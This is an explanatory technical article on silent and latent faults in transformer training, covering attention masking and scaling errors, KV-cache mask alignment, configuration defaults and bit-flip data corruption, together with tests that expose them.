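# Silent faults in transformer training: errors that leave the loss curve normal and every value finite

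## How a transformer trains and what its monitors measure

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models use this design. In training, a program runs the network on a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to reduce the error. A large run repeats this cycle millions of times. According to the *SmolLM3* announcement, Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and tools, trained the three-billion-parameter model on 384 GPUs for 24 days, with 2.36 million tokens in each batch.

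Some errors, such as a mismatched matrix shape or a GPU running out of memory, stop a training run at once. A silent fault raises no exception or alarm, and people find it only by inspecting the model or its outputs. A latent fault produces a symptom only after long operation or under rare conditions. Either kind can be present while the loss falls smoothly and every value stays finite, partly because of how the network computes and partly because of what engineers measure during training.

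### One transformer block

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector starts the token's residual stream, the running representation to which every layer adds its output. The layers are grouped into blocks that run one after another. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a small but otherwise standard example with 51 million parameters, eight blocks and 512 numbers per token.

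Before attention, the block normalizes a copy of the vector. RMSNorm, the common variant, divides the copy by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so the attention layer receives inputs of similar size regardless of what the stream has accumulated. Learned matrices, the QKV projections, then turn each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. The attention layer uses queries and keys to match tokens with one another, and values to pass content between them. Sengupta's model does this in eight parallel "heads", each with queries and keys of 64 numbers.

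Let Q, K and V stand for the queries, keys and values of a whole sequence, one row per token. A head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k + M) V

where d_k is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. For random vectors the typical size of a dot product grows with √d_k, so the head divides by √d_k (8 in this model) to keep the numbers in a workable range. The result is the attention score. The mask M adds zero to a score where the model may use a token and minus infinity where it may not. A language model masks all later tokens, since it could otherwise copy the answer it has to predict. Softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides each by the row's total, which yields attention weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a masked token gets exactly zero. The head's output for a token is the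 average of the values under these weights.

Another matrix combines the heads' outputs, and the block adds the result to the residual stream. The feed-forward layer also normalizes its input, computes an output and adds it to the stream. After the last block, the model converts each vector into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary.

The training loss comes from these probabilities. For a single token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the loss as the average of this cross-entropy over all n tokens:

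L = −(1/n) Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The vocabulary in Sengupta's study has 50,304 entries, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has a loss of 10.8 nats. The best configuration in that study finished near 3.68 nats, which is the uncertainty of an even choice among about 40 tokens.

Next, backpropagation computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Most recipes then clip the gradient. If its overall length exceeds a limit, the program scales the whole gradient down to that limit. Sengupta and SmolLM3 both use a limit of 1. An optimizer, usually AdamW, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using running averages of recent gradients to set the step.

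Gradient descent lowers the loss of whatever function the code computes, and nothing in the training loop checks that function against the intended design. If one attention layer is wrong, the residual stream still carries each token's representation past it. Softmax still turns any finite scores into weights that sum to one, and the rest of the network adjusts to the faulty layer much as it would to a correct one. A network with such a fault can therefore still learn a good deal, though less than it would have without the fault.

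A trained model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The program stores these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Ordinary training does not use this cache because the whole text already exists, so the model can compute the keys and values of every position at once.

### What the usual monitors measure

Engineers monitor a training run through a few numbers. They look first at the training loss because the program already computes it at every step. A spike or plateau in the loss curve is a reason to investigate. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that Amazon uses to validate training runs, explains the limits of a falling curve as evidence. The curve shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, but not whether those are the right tokens, whether saving and loading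 preserve the weights, or whether each step updates the parameters correctly.

A fault can also make the loss too low, which an alarm that reacts only to a rising loss would miss. During Sengupta's development work, a GPU routine for RMSNorm let a position use information from the next token, and the loss became very low. The leak occurred only at a particular row width, so tests on narrower models had missed it. Sengupta exposed it by changing future tokens at the model's actual width.

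The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gradient entries across all parameters. It reacts to large disturbances. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports jumps in the norm after fault injection, but uses them only as an auxiliary signal because a jump does not establish that the resulting update does harm. Because the norm combines all parameters, an error in a small group of weights barely changes it. Wen and colleagues found such an error in DeepSeek-V4-Flash under tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices of one layer across several GPUs, called ranks. With eight ranks, the framework summed one gradient across them twice, so the weights that normalize the queries received eight times their correct gradient. If those weights normally contributed one hundred-thousandth of the squared norm, multiplying their gradient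 by eight would raise the total norm by about 0.03%.

Checks for invalid values look for NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as zero divided by zero) and Inf (a number too large for its format). They take little compute and catch real failures, but their placement matters. In Sengupta's mixture-of-experts model, the router, which decides which sub-networks process a token, could produce finite outputs and non-finite gradients at the same time because a squared denominator became too small to represent during differentiation. A check on outputs alone would have missed this. Clipping can also hide the problem. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* notes that a gradient norm of infinity makes the clipped gradient collapse to zero, whereas NaN halts training. These checks test only whether a number is finite, so they miss wrong numbers of ordinary size.

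Periodic evaluations, in which developers save a checkpoint and run it on benchmark tasks, come closest to measuring what they want from the model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how such evaluations caught a fault in the training of SmolLM3. The logs looked fine for two days. At about one trillion tokens, the three-billion-parameter model scored lower than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same point in training. The new model's loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, so the team needed the predecessor's intermediate checkpoints, which it had kept, to tell that the scores were rising too slowly.

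Benchmark scores fluctuate as well. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates the noise between runs with different random seeds from the noise between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Measuring seed noise means training the same model several times, which takes too much compute at large scale, so the paper proposes using the spread over the last few checkpoints instead. This is practical for comparing models but less useful for detecting a fault present from the first step, because such a fault lowers the scores of all checkpoints alike.

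Teams also watch throughput and GPU temperatures, which reflect the speed and health of the machines, not the correctness of the result. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) criticizes all the high-level signals teams use because they were not designed to detect errors, are noisy, sometimes arrive only periodically, and give little indication of the cause. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, March 2026) still describes current practice as relying on coarse signals.

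### What an average leaves out

The loss has a further weakness that no improvement in measurement removes. It is a mean over a very large number of tokens, and a mean can hide severe damage to a few of them. Take a fault that affects 0.2% of tokens and costs 0.5 nats on each. The mean loss rises by

0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 nats.

For each affected token, a 0.5-nat increase in loss divides the probability of the correct token by e^0.5, a cut of about 39%. In a SmolLM3 batch this would happen to about 4,700 tokens at every step, but the loss curve would change only in the third decimal place.

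Fault-free runs differ from one another by more than that. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports five runs of a 50-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Their final validation losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, nearly all of it from the seed rather than the choice of validation text. Higher learning rates or smaller batches made the seed effect up to three times larger. Sengupta estimates 0.0036 nats for a model of similar size. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares whole training curves instead of end points, and finds that repeated runs of a 124-million-parameter model differ by a little over 0.01 nats on average.

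Repeated runs could in principle reveal the shift of 0.001, but with a standard deviation of 0.0027, it would take nearly sixty runs with the fault and as many without it for the difference between the two averages to reach twice its standard error. Nobody does this with a large model. All three estimates of run-to-run variation come from small models, so the spread may well be different at billions of parameters.

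The tokens that a fault damages may also be ones that matter for downstream performance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens in natural text counted as "key" tokens, whose prediction depends strongly on distant context. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on those tokens tracked performance on downstream tasks closely, with a correlation of about −0.96. On the other 91%, the correlation was essentially zero. These correlations are across models and are not direct evidence about faults. But attention is the part of the network that brings in distant context, so a fault there could plausibly damage the key tokens, and averaging the loss over all tokens would dilute that damage.

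A fault can go unnoticed when the tokens it affects are left out of the average loss. Wen and colleagues found that a training setup for GLM-5.3-Flash excluded the token marking the end of a reply from the loss. The model therefore received no training in when to stop, but the loss fell as usual because it still included the rest of each conversation.

### Three meanings of a normal loss

Reports of silent faults often mention that the loss "looked normal", but the meaning of "normal" depends on what the loss was compared with. Wen and colleagues use nearly those words for a run that stored its weights in a 16-bit format with few digits. Rounding erased most of the updates because they were so small, and 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value.

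In the weakest sense, a loss curve is normal if it falls without a visible jump, which can be checked from the curve alone. A very large error can pass this test. When one framework loaded the model gpt-oss-20b, it transposed a matrix in each of the 32 experts (the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts layer). The matrices were square, so no shape check failed. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed Amazon's checks for stable training. Anyone who knew the expected starting value would have spotted the error immediately.

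A stronger claim is that the loss lies within run-to-run variation, the range that fault-free runs cover when they differ only in seed or rounding. Showing this requires several such runs, or at least a credible figure for the range from a similar model. The transposed matrices put the loss far outside this range, while the shift of 0.001 nats keeps it inside.

In the strictest sense, a loss curve is normal if it equals that of a twin, a run with the same seed, data and settings but without the fault. The two runs share their random choices, so apart from the fault's effect, they differ by little more than rounding. Wen and colleagues report that after a restart from a checkpoint, the optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash had lost its count of steps taken, and the loss departed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. On a loss of 2 nats,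 0.02% is 0.0004 nats, so comparison with a twin that repeatable could reveal even the shift of 0.001.

A twin requires a second run, however, and that run must be long enough for the fault to show. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared a correct program with one that selected the wrong word embeddings (the vectors looked up at the start) under tensor parallelism. The loss and gradient norm stayed close to the correct run's for many steps. The losses did not differ by 3% until after 4,000 iterations, which took more than six hours. Developers commonly choose an ad hoc threshold of a few percent, so a shorter comparison would have missed the fault.

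A training run's loss can fall smoothly and still be higher than it would be without a fault. SmolLM3's loss was smooth, but when Hugging Face trained a smaller model with and without the suspected fault, the faulty version had a consistently higher loss. Conversely, a run's loss can jump and then settle near its earlier course. Even if the loss matches that of an otherwise identical run without the fault, the model may not be correct. Defective machines have produced the same loss with different weights, and a fault in the KV cache doesn't change the training loss, because training never executes that code.

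### How often reported faults are silent

Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, give the main figures on how common such faults are. They searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face forums for Python-related reports from January 2021 to December 2024, using keywords such as "attention", "multihead" and "transformer". They included GitHub issues only if closed, Stack Overflow posts only with an accepted answer and a score of at least 5, and forum threads only with two or more replies. The search returned 861 items. Removing feature requests, tutorials and general discussion left 812, of which 773 were faults in models with attention. After removing duplicates and reports with too little technical detail, they had 555 faults from 96 projects.

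Two of the researchers labelled every fault by component, symptom and root cause. They labelled 50 cases together and the rest independently, then resolved disagreements by discussion. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for agreement by chance) between 0.85 and 0.93 on the three labels. Of the 555 faults, 292 were specific to attention. The rest were general programming errors or were already covered by existing classifications of neural-network faults. Masking accounted for 25% of the attention-specific faults, QKV projections and the handling of heads for 21.9%, and the choice and integration of attention kernels (optimized GPU routines) for 18.5%. Score computation accounted for 13.0%, positional information for 11.6%, the KV cache for 7.9%, and the selection of an attention variant for 2.1%.

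Of the 292 faults, 63.8% had an explicit symptom, such as a crash or an error message. Another 21.9% were silent and 14.2% latent, about 105 faults in total. Jahan and colleagues state that silent and latent symptoms are about twice as common among these faults as in a sample of 384 faults from older convolutional and recurrent networks. They give no percentage for that sample, so "about twice" is hard to check and is best read as a rough estimate.

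The 21.9% also includes faults that only slow a model down. In one issue, the serving library vLLM switched to a slower attention kernel without warning because its fast kernel did not support the model's head size. The issue concerned latency, not wrong answers. Faults that silently produce wrong results must therefore make up less than 21.9% of this collection.

The method of collection has the opposite effect, because it misses faults that nobody noticed, and silent faults are the most likely to go unnoticed. A closed issue records a problem that somebody noticed, reported and saw resolved, and a forum thread records one that puzzled somebody enough to ask. The 88 silent training errors that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues gathered for *Training with Confidence* have the same limitation, since 70 came from GitHub issues and 16 from forums. That collection is more useful for showing the range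 of causes, with 32% of the errors in user code, 32% in the training framework, 12% in mathematical operations, 12% in hardware and 8% in compilers.

In a study at Amazon, Wen and colleagues searched for faults instead of relying on reports. They compared each part of a run with a trusted reference, for five recent models on three frameworks, and found 61 problems, of which 32 (52%) were silent. At least 16 of those were in runs that had passed the checks on whole training runs. The silent share is not directly comparable with the 21.9% in the taxonomy, because Amazon's checks covered everything from data preparation to serving, on models so new that their code had seen little use. Still, a higher share is what one would expect if reports miss many of the faults that produce no symptom.

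## Attention scores computed with the wrong formula or mask

About 111 of the 292 attention-specific faults that Jahan and colleagues classified are in masking or score computation. Many cause an immediate crash, often because the mask has the wrong shape. The others leave every shape valid and every number finite, and their effects vary widely. Training can correct a missing scale factor, softmax cancels some errors entirely, and a leaking mask lowers the loss while ruining the model.

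### The standard order of operations

An attention layer scales and masks the scores, applies softmax, applies dropout if the recipe includes it, and then multiplies the weights by the values. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training and enlarges the others to compensate, so that the network does not depend on any one of them. The reference code in PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* follows this order. NVIDIA describes the same order for its attention library, with scaling, bias and masking before softmax and dropout after it.

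The taxonomy contradicts this, because it lists dropout after softmax as a common error. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, takes the opposite view. Its benchmark of deliberately broken models treats dropout before softmax as the fault.

The benchmark matches the standard design, which applies dropout to attention weights rather than scores. Dropping a weight removes one token's contribution for that step, but dropping a score only sets it to zero, which is an ordinary score, so a token with a score of −3 would gain weight. If the code hides tokens with a large negative number instead of minus infinity, dropping that number makes a hidden token visible. Some of the score faults in the taxonomy may therefore be correct code.

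The taxonomy associates masking faults with attention rows whose sum differs from one by more than a millionth. Dropout also changes these sums, so a correct layer with dropout switched on will fail this check unless the program measures the weights before dropout.

### A missing scale factor

The division by √d_k is easy to leave out, and the code runs without it. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that the division gives the scores a variance of 1 if the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two entries then has variance 1, and the dot product adds d_k of them, so its variance is d_k. Dividing the dot product by √d_k divides its variance by d_k.

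With d_k = 64, the scores therefore have a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1 when the division by √d_k is missing. If two tokens' scores should differ by 1, softmax should give them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Without the division, the scores differ by 8 and the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003. Both pairs of weights are finite and sum to one, so a check for invalid values doesn't detect the error. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) gives an example with scores of 760, 752 and 750, where the first is only about 1% larger than the second but takes more than 99.9% of the weight.

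Such lopsided weights slow learning. The suspected reason for scaling in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, is that large dot products push softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention* (2023) simulated random queries and keys and found that, without scaling, softmax outputs cluster near zero even with keys of length 16. In the two-token example, the derivative of a weight w with respect to its score is w(1 − w), which falls from 0.197 to 0.00034. Omitting the division also removes a factor of 1/8 from the chain rule, which partly offsets this drop, so the gradient that reaches the query is about 73 times smaller than it should be.

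Training can undo the error, though. Writing x_i and x_j for the normalized vectors of two tokens, the correct score is

x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_k

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Only the product of the two matrices matters. A model without the division can shrink W_Q by a factor of 8, or both matrices by a factor of about 2.8, and then compute exactly the same attention as a correct model. The fault puts no limit on what the model can represent. It changes the starting point and the path of training. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes a factor on the scores as a change of temperature, which makes the attention weights more or less concentrated, and temperature is something that training adjusts anyway.

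The initial effect of omitting the division by the square root of the head size depends on the starting weights, because real models do not begin with queries and keys of unit variance. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) draws its initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 and calculates that the dot products then have a spread of only 0.0032 with 64-number heads. Softmax is then almost uniform with or without the division. But the calculation applies to token vectors of length one, and RMSNorm produces vectors whose length is about the square root of their width. With the same initial weights, a width of 512 and heads of 64, the spread would be about 0.2 with the division and 1.6 without it. At a width of 4,096 with heads of 128, it would be about 1.6 with the division and 18.5 without it. These figures are rough, since developers often initialize large models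 with smaller weights, but they suggest that a small test model could start almost normally while a large one built from the same code starts with nearly all attention on single tokens.

Heads that start this way may learn more slowly, or settle into poor patterns before the weights have shrunk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also places the danger early in training. It is unclear how much of the damage remains at the end. The taxonomy gives no measurement to support its remark that a missing √d_k "can mimic overfitting". Softmax absorbs part of a moderate change in scores, and Jahan and colleagues offer this as one reason why many injected score faults had no measurable effect on their text-generating models. The loss of a run with this fault is probably normal only in that it falls smoothly. If the initial scores are large, an otherwise identical run that divides by √d_k would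 probably show a different loss in the first steps, but the gap between the final losses could be within run-to-run variation.

A model that has adapted to a wrong attention formula can still fail when it runs on correct code, because its weights fit only the faulty version. For example, PyTorch's attention function divides scores by √d_k unless the caller specifies another scale. If someone trains a model without the division and then serves it through that function, every score is divided by eight when d_k is 64. A pair of attention weights that should be 0.73 and 0.27 becomes 0.53 and 0.47. The training loss doesn't reveal the mismatch, because it is computed with the same code the weights were fitted to. A developer can find it in seconds by feeding the same random queries, keys and values to both implementations and comparing the outputs.

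Searching the source code for a missing scaling factor is less reliable because some models omit it on purpose. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, for example, normalizes the queries and keys and multiplies their product by a learned number instead.

### Errors that softmax cancels

Some wrong scores do no harm at all. Adding a constant c to every score in a row multiplies each exponential by e^c, and the same factor appears in the row's total, so it cancels:

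e^(s_j + c) / Σ e^(s_m + c) = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_m)

Ordinary softmax code depends on this property. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) explains that implementations subtract the largest score in a row before exponentiating, which prevents overflow and leaves the weights unchanged.

An error in the key bias is the clearest example of a harmless error. Some models add a learned vector b_K to every key. This adds the term q_i · b_K to the score of query q_i with key k_j. The term is the same for every j in the row, so it cancels in the softmax. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) concludes that the key bias plays no role in attention. A program could load it incorrectly, overwrite it or never train it, and the model's outputs and loss would stay the same apart from rounding.

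A query bias b_Q adds b_Q · k_j, which varies by key and therefore changes the attention weights. A value bias adds the same vector to every output of the head, because the weights sum to one. An error in the value bias reaches the residual stream, but the next layer's bias can compensate for it during training.

Whether a wrong key bias is harmless depends on how the model represents positions. Many current language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If the program adds the bias before the rotation, the extra term in each score depends on the distance between the two tokens, so it varies along the row and a wrong key bias changes the attention weights. Dropout before softmax would also break the cancellation, because it would remove the constant from some scores and enlarge it in others. A large constant can also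 cause errors in low-precision arithmetic. Near 1,000, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can only store multiples of 4, so adding a constant that large to a row would round away most of the differences between its scores.

A check that compares raw scores or weights between two runs can therefore flag a harmless difference. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) subtracts each row's mean from its scores before analyzing them, which removes only the part that doesn't affect the softmax output. A missing division by √d_k would still be visible in these centred scores, since it multiplies them all by the same factor. Lee also derives a training monitor for individual heads from how keys spread the variation in scores over many positions.

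### A causal mask that lets future tokens through

If a causal mask fails completely, the model can see every token it is supposed to predict, and the loss falls so low that most engineers would become suspicious. A partial failure is more dangerous because the loss curve stays smooth and looks normal or slightly better than normal. Suppose the correct loss is 3 nats and a fault reveals the next token at 1% of positions, where the model learns to copy it. The mean loss falls by about 0.03 nats, roughly ten times the seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.0027 nats in the OpenEuroLLM runs. A team that had just changed its recipe would probably attribute the improvement to that change. If the fault reveals the next token at only 0.1% of positions, the loss falls by about 0.003 nats, which is hard to tell from seed noise.

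Validation loss does not expose the fault if the same code processes the held-out text, because the leak lowers that loss too. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also fail to expose it, because many of them feed each possible answer to the model and compare the probabilities, which again puts the later tokens in the input. The damage appears when the model generates text, because the tokens it learned to copy do not exist yet.

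A fault in PyTorch 2.0 could produce such a leak. Users of its multi-head attention module could request causal masking with a setting called `is_causal` instead of supplying a mask. But the module also returned the attention weights by default, and the separate code path for doing so ignored the setting. PyTorch's *[Better Transformer] make is_causal a hint and force attn_mask to be set*, the developers' description of the repair, says they missed the fault because PyTorch's own transformer modules always passed an explicit mask and never relied on the setting. The repair requires users to supply the mask and treats `is_causal` only as a hint about the mask's form. Added checks flag calls that give the hint without a mask. The description reports wrong results from the module but doesn't mention any spoiled training run.

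The direct test for a leak is to change a later token and check that earlier outputs stay the same. With dropout off, the developer runs a sequence through the model, stores the output at every position, then replaces the token at position t and runs the sequence again. Outputs before t must be the same, and the output at t should change, which confirms that the replacement reached the model. A masked token has a weight of exactly zero, so the earlier outputs should match to the last bit, unless the GPU routine adds numbers in a varying order, in which case the comparison needs a small tolerance.

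The test takes two forward passes, far less computation than training a twin. It has to use the same width, sequence length, number format and GPU routine as the real run, because a leak can depend on any of them. Sengupta's leak through RMSNorm, for example, depended on the width. Repeating the test for several values of t can catch leaks that affect only some positions, such as those at the edge of a block that the GPU processes together.

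A different approach is to measure how much attention weight falls on later positions, which should be zero. Jahan and colleagues record this quantity in their benchmark as "future attention mass". A nonzero value places the fault in the attention layer, but the measure misses leaks that put no weight on later positions. Sengupta's leak, for example, was outside the attention computation. The measure also misses code that applies the mask after softmax, an error that the taxonomy lists. Such code sets the future weights to zero, so the future attention mass is zero. But softmax has already included the future tokens' scores in the total by which it divides the row, so they still affect the size of the remaining weights. Changing a later token would reveal the error by altering the earlier outputs.

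### Masks that fail only outside training

Some masks are correct during training but wrong when the model generates text. The training loss is then exactly what it would be without the fault.

A report in PyTorch's issue tracker, number 103082, concerns generation with a KV cache. During training, a sequence has as many queries as keys and the causal mask is square. With a cache, there are queries only for the new tokens, so the mask is a rectangle, and its triangle can start from either corner. With three new tokens and five keys in total, where 1 marks a token that the model may use, the two versions are:

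```
upper left       lower right
1 0 0 0 0        1 1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0 0        1 1 1 1 0
1 1 1 0 0        1 1 1 1 1
```

The version on the right is correct here because the three new tokens come last in the sequence, but PyTorch's `is_causal` setting produces the version on the left. A user in the forum thread *Scaled_dot_product_attention not useful for inference* worked through this example while writing code to process long prompts in chunks. With the user's sizes, chunks of 1,024 tokens and 65,536 keys, no new token could use any of the most recent 64,512 keys. If the program generates one token at a time, the mask has a single row, and the new token can use only the first token of the text. All values remain finite and the weights still sum to one.

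Jahan and colleagues summarize the repair for issue 103082 as correcting the mask so that a new token uses the right stored keys. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.attention.bias* provides both versions of the mask ready-made and notes that they are identical when the numbers of queries and keys are equal. That is why training cannot reveal the fault. PyTorch also documents the upper-left alignment, so a program that uses it by mistake is still using the library validly. A suitable test is to process a text once in full and once in pieces with stored keys, then compare the outputs.

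Masks can also go wrong when code moves between functions with different conventions. In PyTorch's attention function, True in a mask means that a token takes part, but in the padding mask of the multi-head attention module it means that the token is hidden. Both masks are Boolean, so an inverted one can pass every type check. Hugging Face's *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* describes an inversion with a slightly different cause. The code for Llama 4, a family of models from Meta, prepared a numeric mask with a very large negative number for hidden tokens, then converted it to True and False. Any number other than zero becomes True, so the hidden tokens became the visible ones. The contributor who fixed it suspected that nobody had tested this variant of the attention code thoroughly.

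Switching a model from training to evaluation can also change which code runs. In the forum thread *TransformerEncoder mask not working with eval() and no_grad()*, users found that PyTorch 1.12.0 did not apply a mask correctly in evaluation mode. Version 1.12.1 fixed the problem, but another user encountered it again in 2.0.0, and 2.0.1 fixed it. One user avoided it by leaving the model in training mode. A related PyTorch fix, *disable src mask for transformer and multiheadattention fastpath*, turns off the faster evaluation code whenever the caller supplies a source mask, and adds a test for that case.

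Requesting the attention weights can make a model run different code. Hugging Face's implementation of Llama had a masking bug that appeared only when the user asked for those weights. The developers fixed it in *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* and repeated the fix for the Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo models, whose code had copied the same logic. They also added tests that the fast and plain implementations give matching outputs. The PyTorch 2.0 fault was also in the code that returned the weights, which ignored the causal setting. An engineer who inspects attention weights to check a mask may therefore see a mask that the training run does not use, so it is safer to test the outputs of the training code itself.

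### A setting that turns off relative attention

A model can also train with a correct formula that its developers did not intend. Microsoft's language model DeBERTa improves on an older model, BERT, partly through relative attention, which compares the content of two tokens and also adds terms to the score that depend on the distance between them. The `relative_attention` setting controls these terms. According to the taxonomy's account of issue 35335 in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the default value turned relative attention off and made the model behave like BERT, without an error message.

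The default is False in both the Hugging Face documentation and the original DeBERTa code, but the released models override it. In the forum thread *Pre-training DeBERTaV2*, a user preparing to train a new model quoted the configuration of a released one, where the setting is true, and asked why the default is different. Anyone who downloads a released model also gets its configuration file, which sets the intended attention, so the fault affects people who train a new model from scratch with the default settings.

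Without relative attention, DeBERTa's loss would still look normal, falling smoothly as BERT's does. A gap in loss could show up only in a comparison with an otherwise identical run that has relative attention switched on, or with a published loss for the real DeBERTa on the same data. Repeated runs of the same configuration would not help, because they would all lack relative attention. The future-token test would not help either, because DeBERTa has no causal mask and is meant to use the tokens on both sides.

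The configuration and the list of parameters are much quicker to check. Relative attention needs its own table of position vectors, which is missing from the parameter list if the model was built without relative attention. Comparing the new model's settings with those of a released model before training would reveal the difference in minutes. All the settings should be compared, because the released configuration also stops the program from adding ordinary position vectors to the input. Someone who copied that setting but left relative attention at its default would train a model with no information about word order.

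## Bit errors in queries and keys: small disturbance now, large deviation later

The attention faults described so far were errors in code, so they recurred every time that code ran. Hardware can also return a wrong number while running correct code. If no exception or hardware alarm reports it, the error is called silent data corruption (SDC). *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected such errors into different parts of a transformer block and tracked the loss. Errors in queries and keys barely disturbed the loss at first. By the end of the run, however, they had moved it further from its correct course than errors in the values or the feed-forward layer, which had a much larger initial effect.

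### Injecting errors into one layer

Xia and colleagues tested two small language models, SmolLM2 (135 million parameters) and NanoChat-GPT (124 million), and injected errors into layer 20 of the first and layer 5 of the second. The SmolLM2 runs covered training steps 1,222 to 2,035, and the NanoChat-GPT runs covered steps 955 to 1,907. At 1% of these steps, about eight in SmolLM2 and ten in NanoChat-GPT, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 randomly chosen numbers in one component's output on one GPU. Separate runs targeted each component, and further runs corrupted the gradients of the same outputs during backpropagation.

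These errors are transient, so each one corrupts a single computation and the next execution is correct. The injection did not directly change the weights, the optimizer's stored averages or the training data, so any lasting damage had to come through the weight updates that followed.

To measure the damage, Xia and colleagues compared each faulty run with a clean twin. Let t_f be the first faulty step and T the last step of the run. The maximum and final loss deviations are

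D_max = max over t_f ≤ t ≤ T of [L_fault(t) − L_clean(t)]

D_final = L_fault(T) − L_clean(T)

Rounding makes even clean runs differ slightly. The losses of repeated clean runs of SmolLM2 differed by at most 0.000456 nats at the final step and by at most 0.0093 at any step. For NanoChat-GPT the figures were 0.000389 and 0.0032. Dividing each fault's deviation by the matching figure gives a ratio, which is above one if the fault moved the loss further than any two clean runs differed.

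A second experiment traced each error through the network with the relative error

R_x = ‖x_fault − x_clean‖₂ / ‖x_clean‖₂

where x is the output of some later component and ‖·‖₂ is the length of a vector. An R_x of 0.1 means that the error is a tenth as long as the correct output, and above 1 the error is longer than the output itself.

### Which errors fade

Errors in the values, the normalization outputs, the feed-forward layer and the block output caused the largest immediate jumps in loss. Over the following correct steps, the loss moved back towards that of the clean run. Errors in the queries and keys caused only modest jumps but left the largest final deviations.

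The result concerns queries and keys as they enter attention, after all preparation steps. NanoChat-GPT normalizes queries and keys after the projection, which absorbs errors in the projection. An error that arose after this normalization still had the lasting effect.

Xia and colleagues list normalization outputs both among the places where errors cause the largest immediate disturbance to the loss and among those where the final loss is most sensitive to errors. This is easy to explain for the normalization before attention, because its output feeds the queries, keys and values, so an error there has both kinds of effect. That does not explain the normalization before the feed-forward layer, which is also on both lists. The contrast is clearer between queries and keys on one side and values and feed-forward outputs on the other.

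Three further tests on SmolLM2 each changed one setting. One reduced the share of faulty steps to 0.1%, or about one step in the whole run. Another moved the errors to layer 10. A third corrupted 1% of each output instead of a fixed 100,000 numbers, because a fixed count is a larger share of a small output. In all three, errors in queries and keys produced final deviations above the range of the clean runs.

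In a run with this fault, the loss curve falls smoothly, and the loss may also lie within the variation between random seeds. A final deviation five times the largest difference between clean SmolLM2 runs would be 0.0023 nats. That is less than the seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.0027 nats in the OpenEuroLLM runs, so only a comparison with a twin would show it.

### How softmax and the residual stream hide the error

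If a bit flip makes one entry of a key far too large, the key's score with every query that uses it changes, possibly by an enormous amount. In a 60-million-parameter model, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* recorded maximum scores between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰ after bit flips in what appears to be the score computation. As long as the scores stay finite, softmax limits the damage. At worst, one token gets all the attention weight or none of it, and the head's output is still a weighted average of correct value vectors.

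An error in a value vector has no such limit. If one entry is 65,536 times too large and its token has an attention weight of 0.1, the entry adds about 6,550 times its correct size to the head's output.

Softmax also shrinks small errors. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that a change in the scores changes the weights by at most half as much, in any of the usual vector norms. For example, if a token has weight w and its score rises by a small amount δ, its weight rises by about w(1 − w)δ and the other weights together fall by the same amount. The total change is about 2w(1 − w)δ. This is largest at w = 0.5, where it equals δ/2, and is only about 0.02δ at w = 0.01.

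Nair also perturbed real attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B and found cases where the ratio reached 0.4999 and 0.4995, so nearly half of a small error in the scores can carry over to the attention weights. For the very large errors that bit flips produce, the fixed range of the attention weights matters much more than this factor of two.

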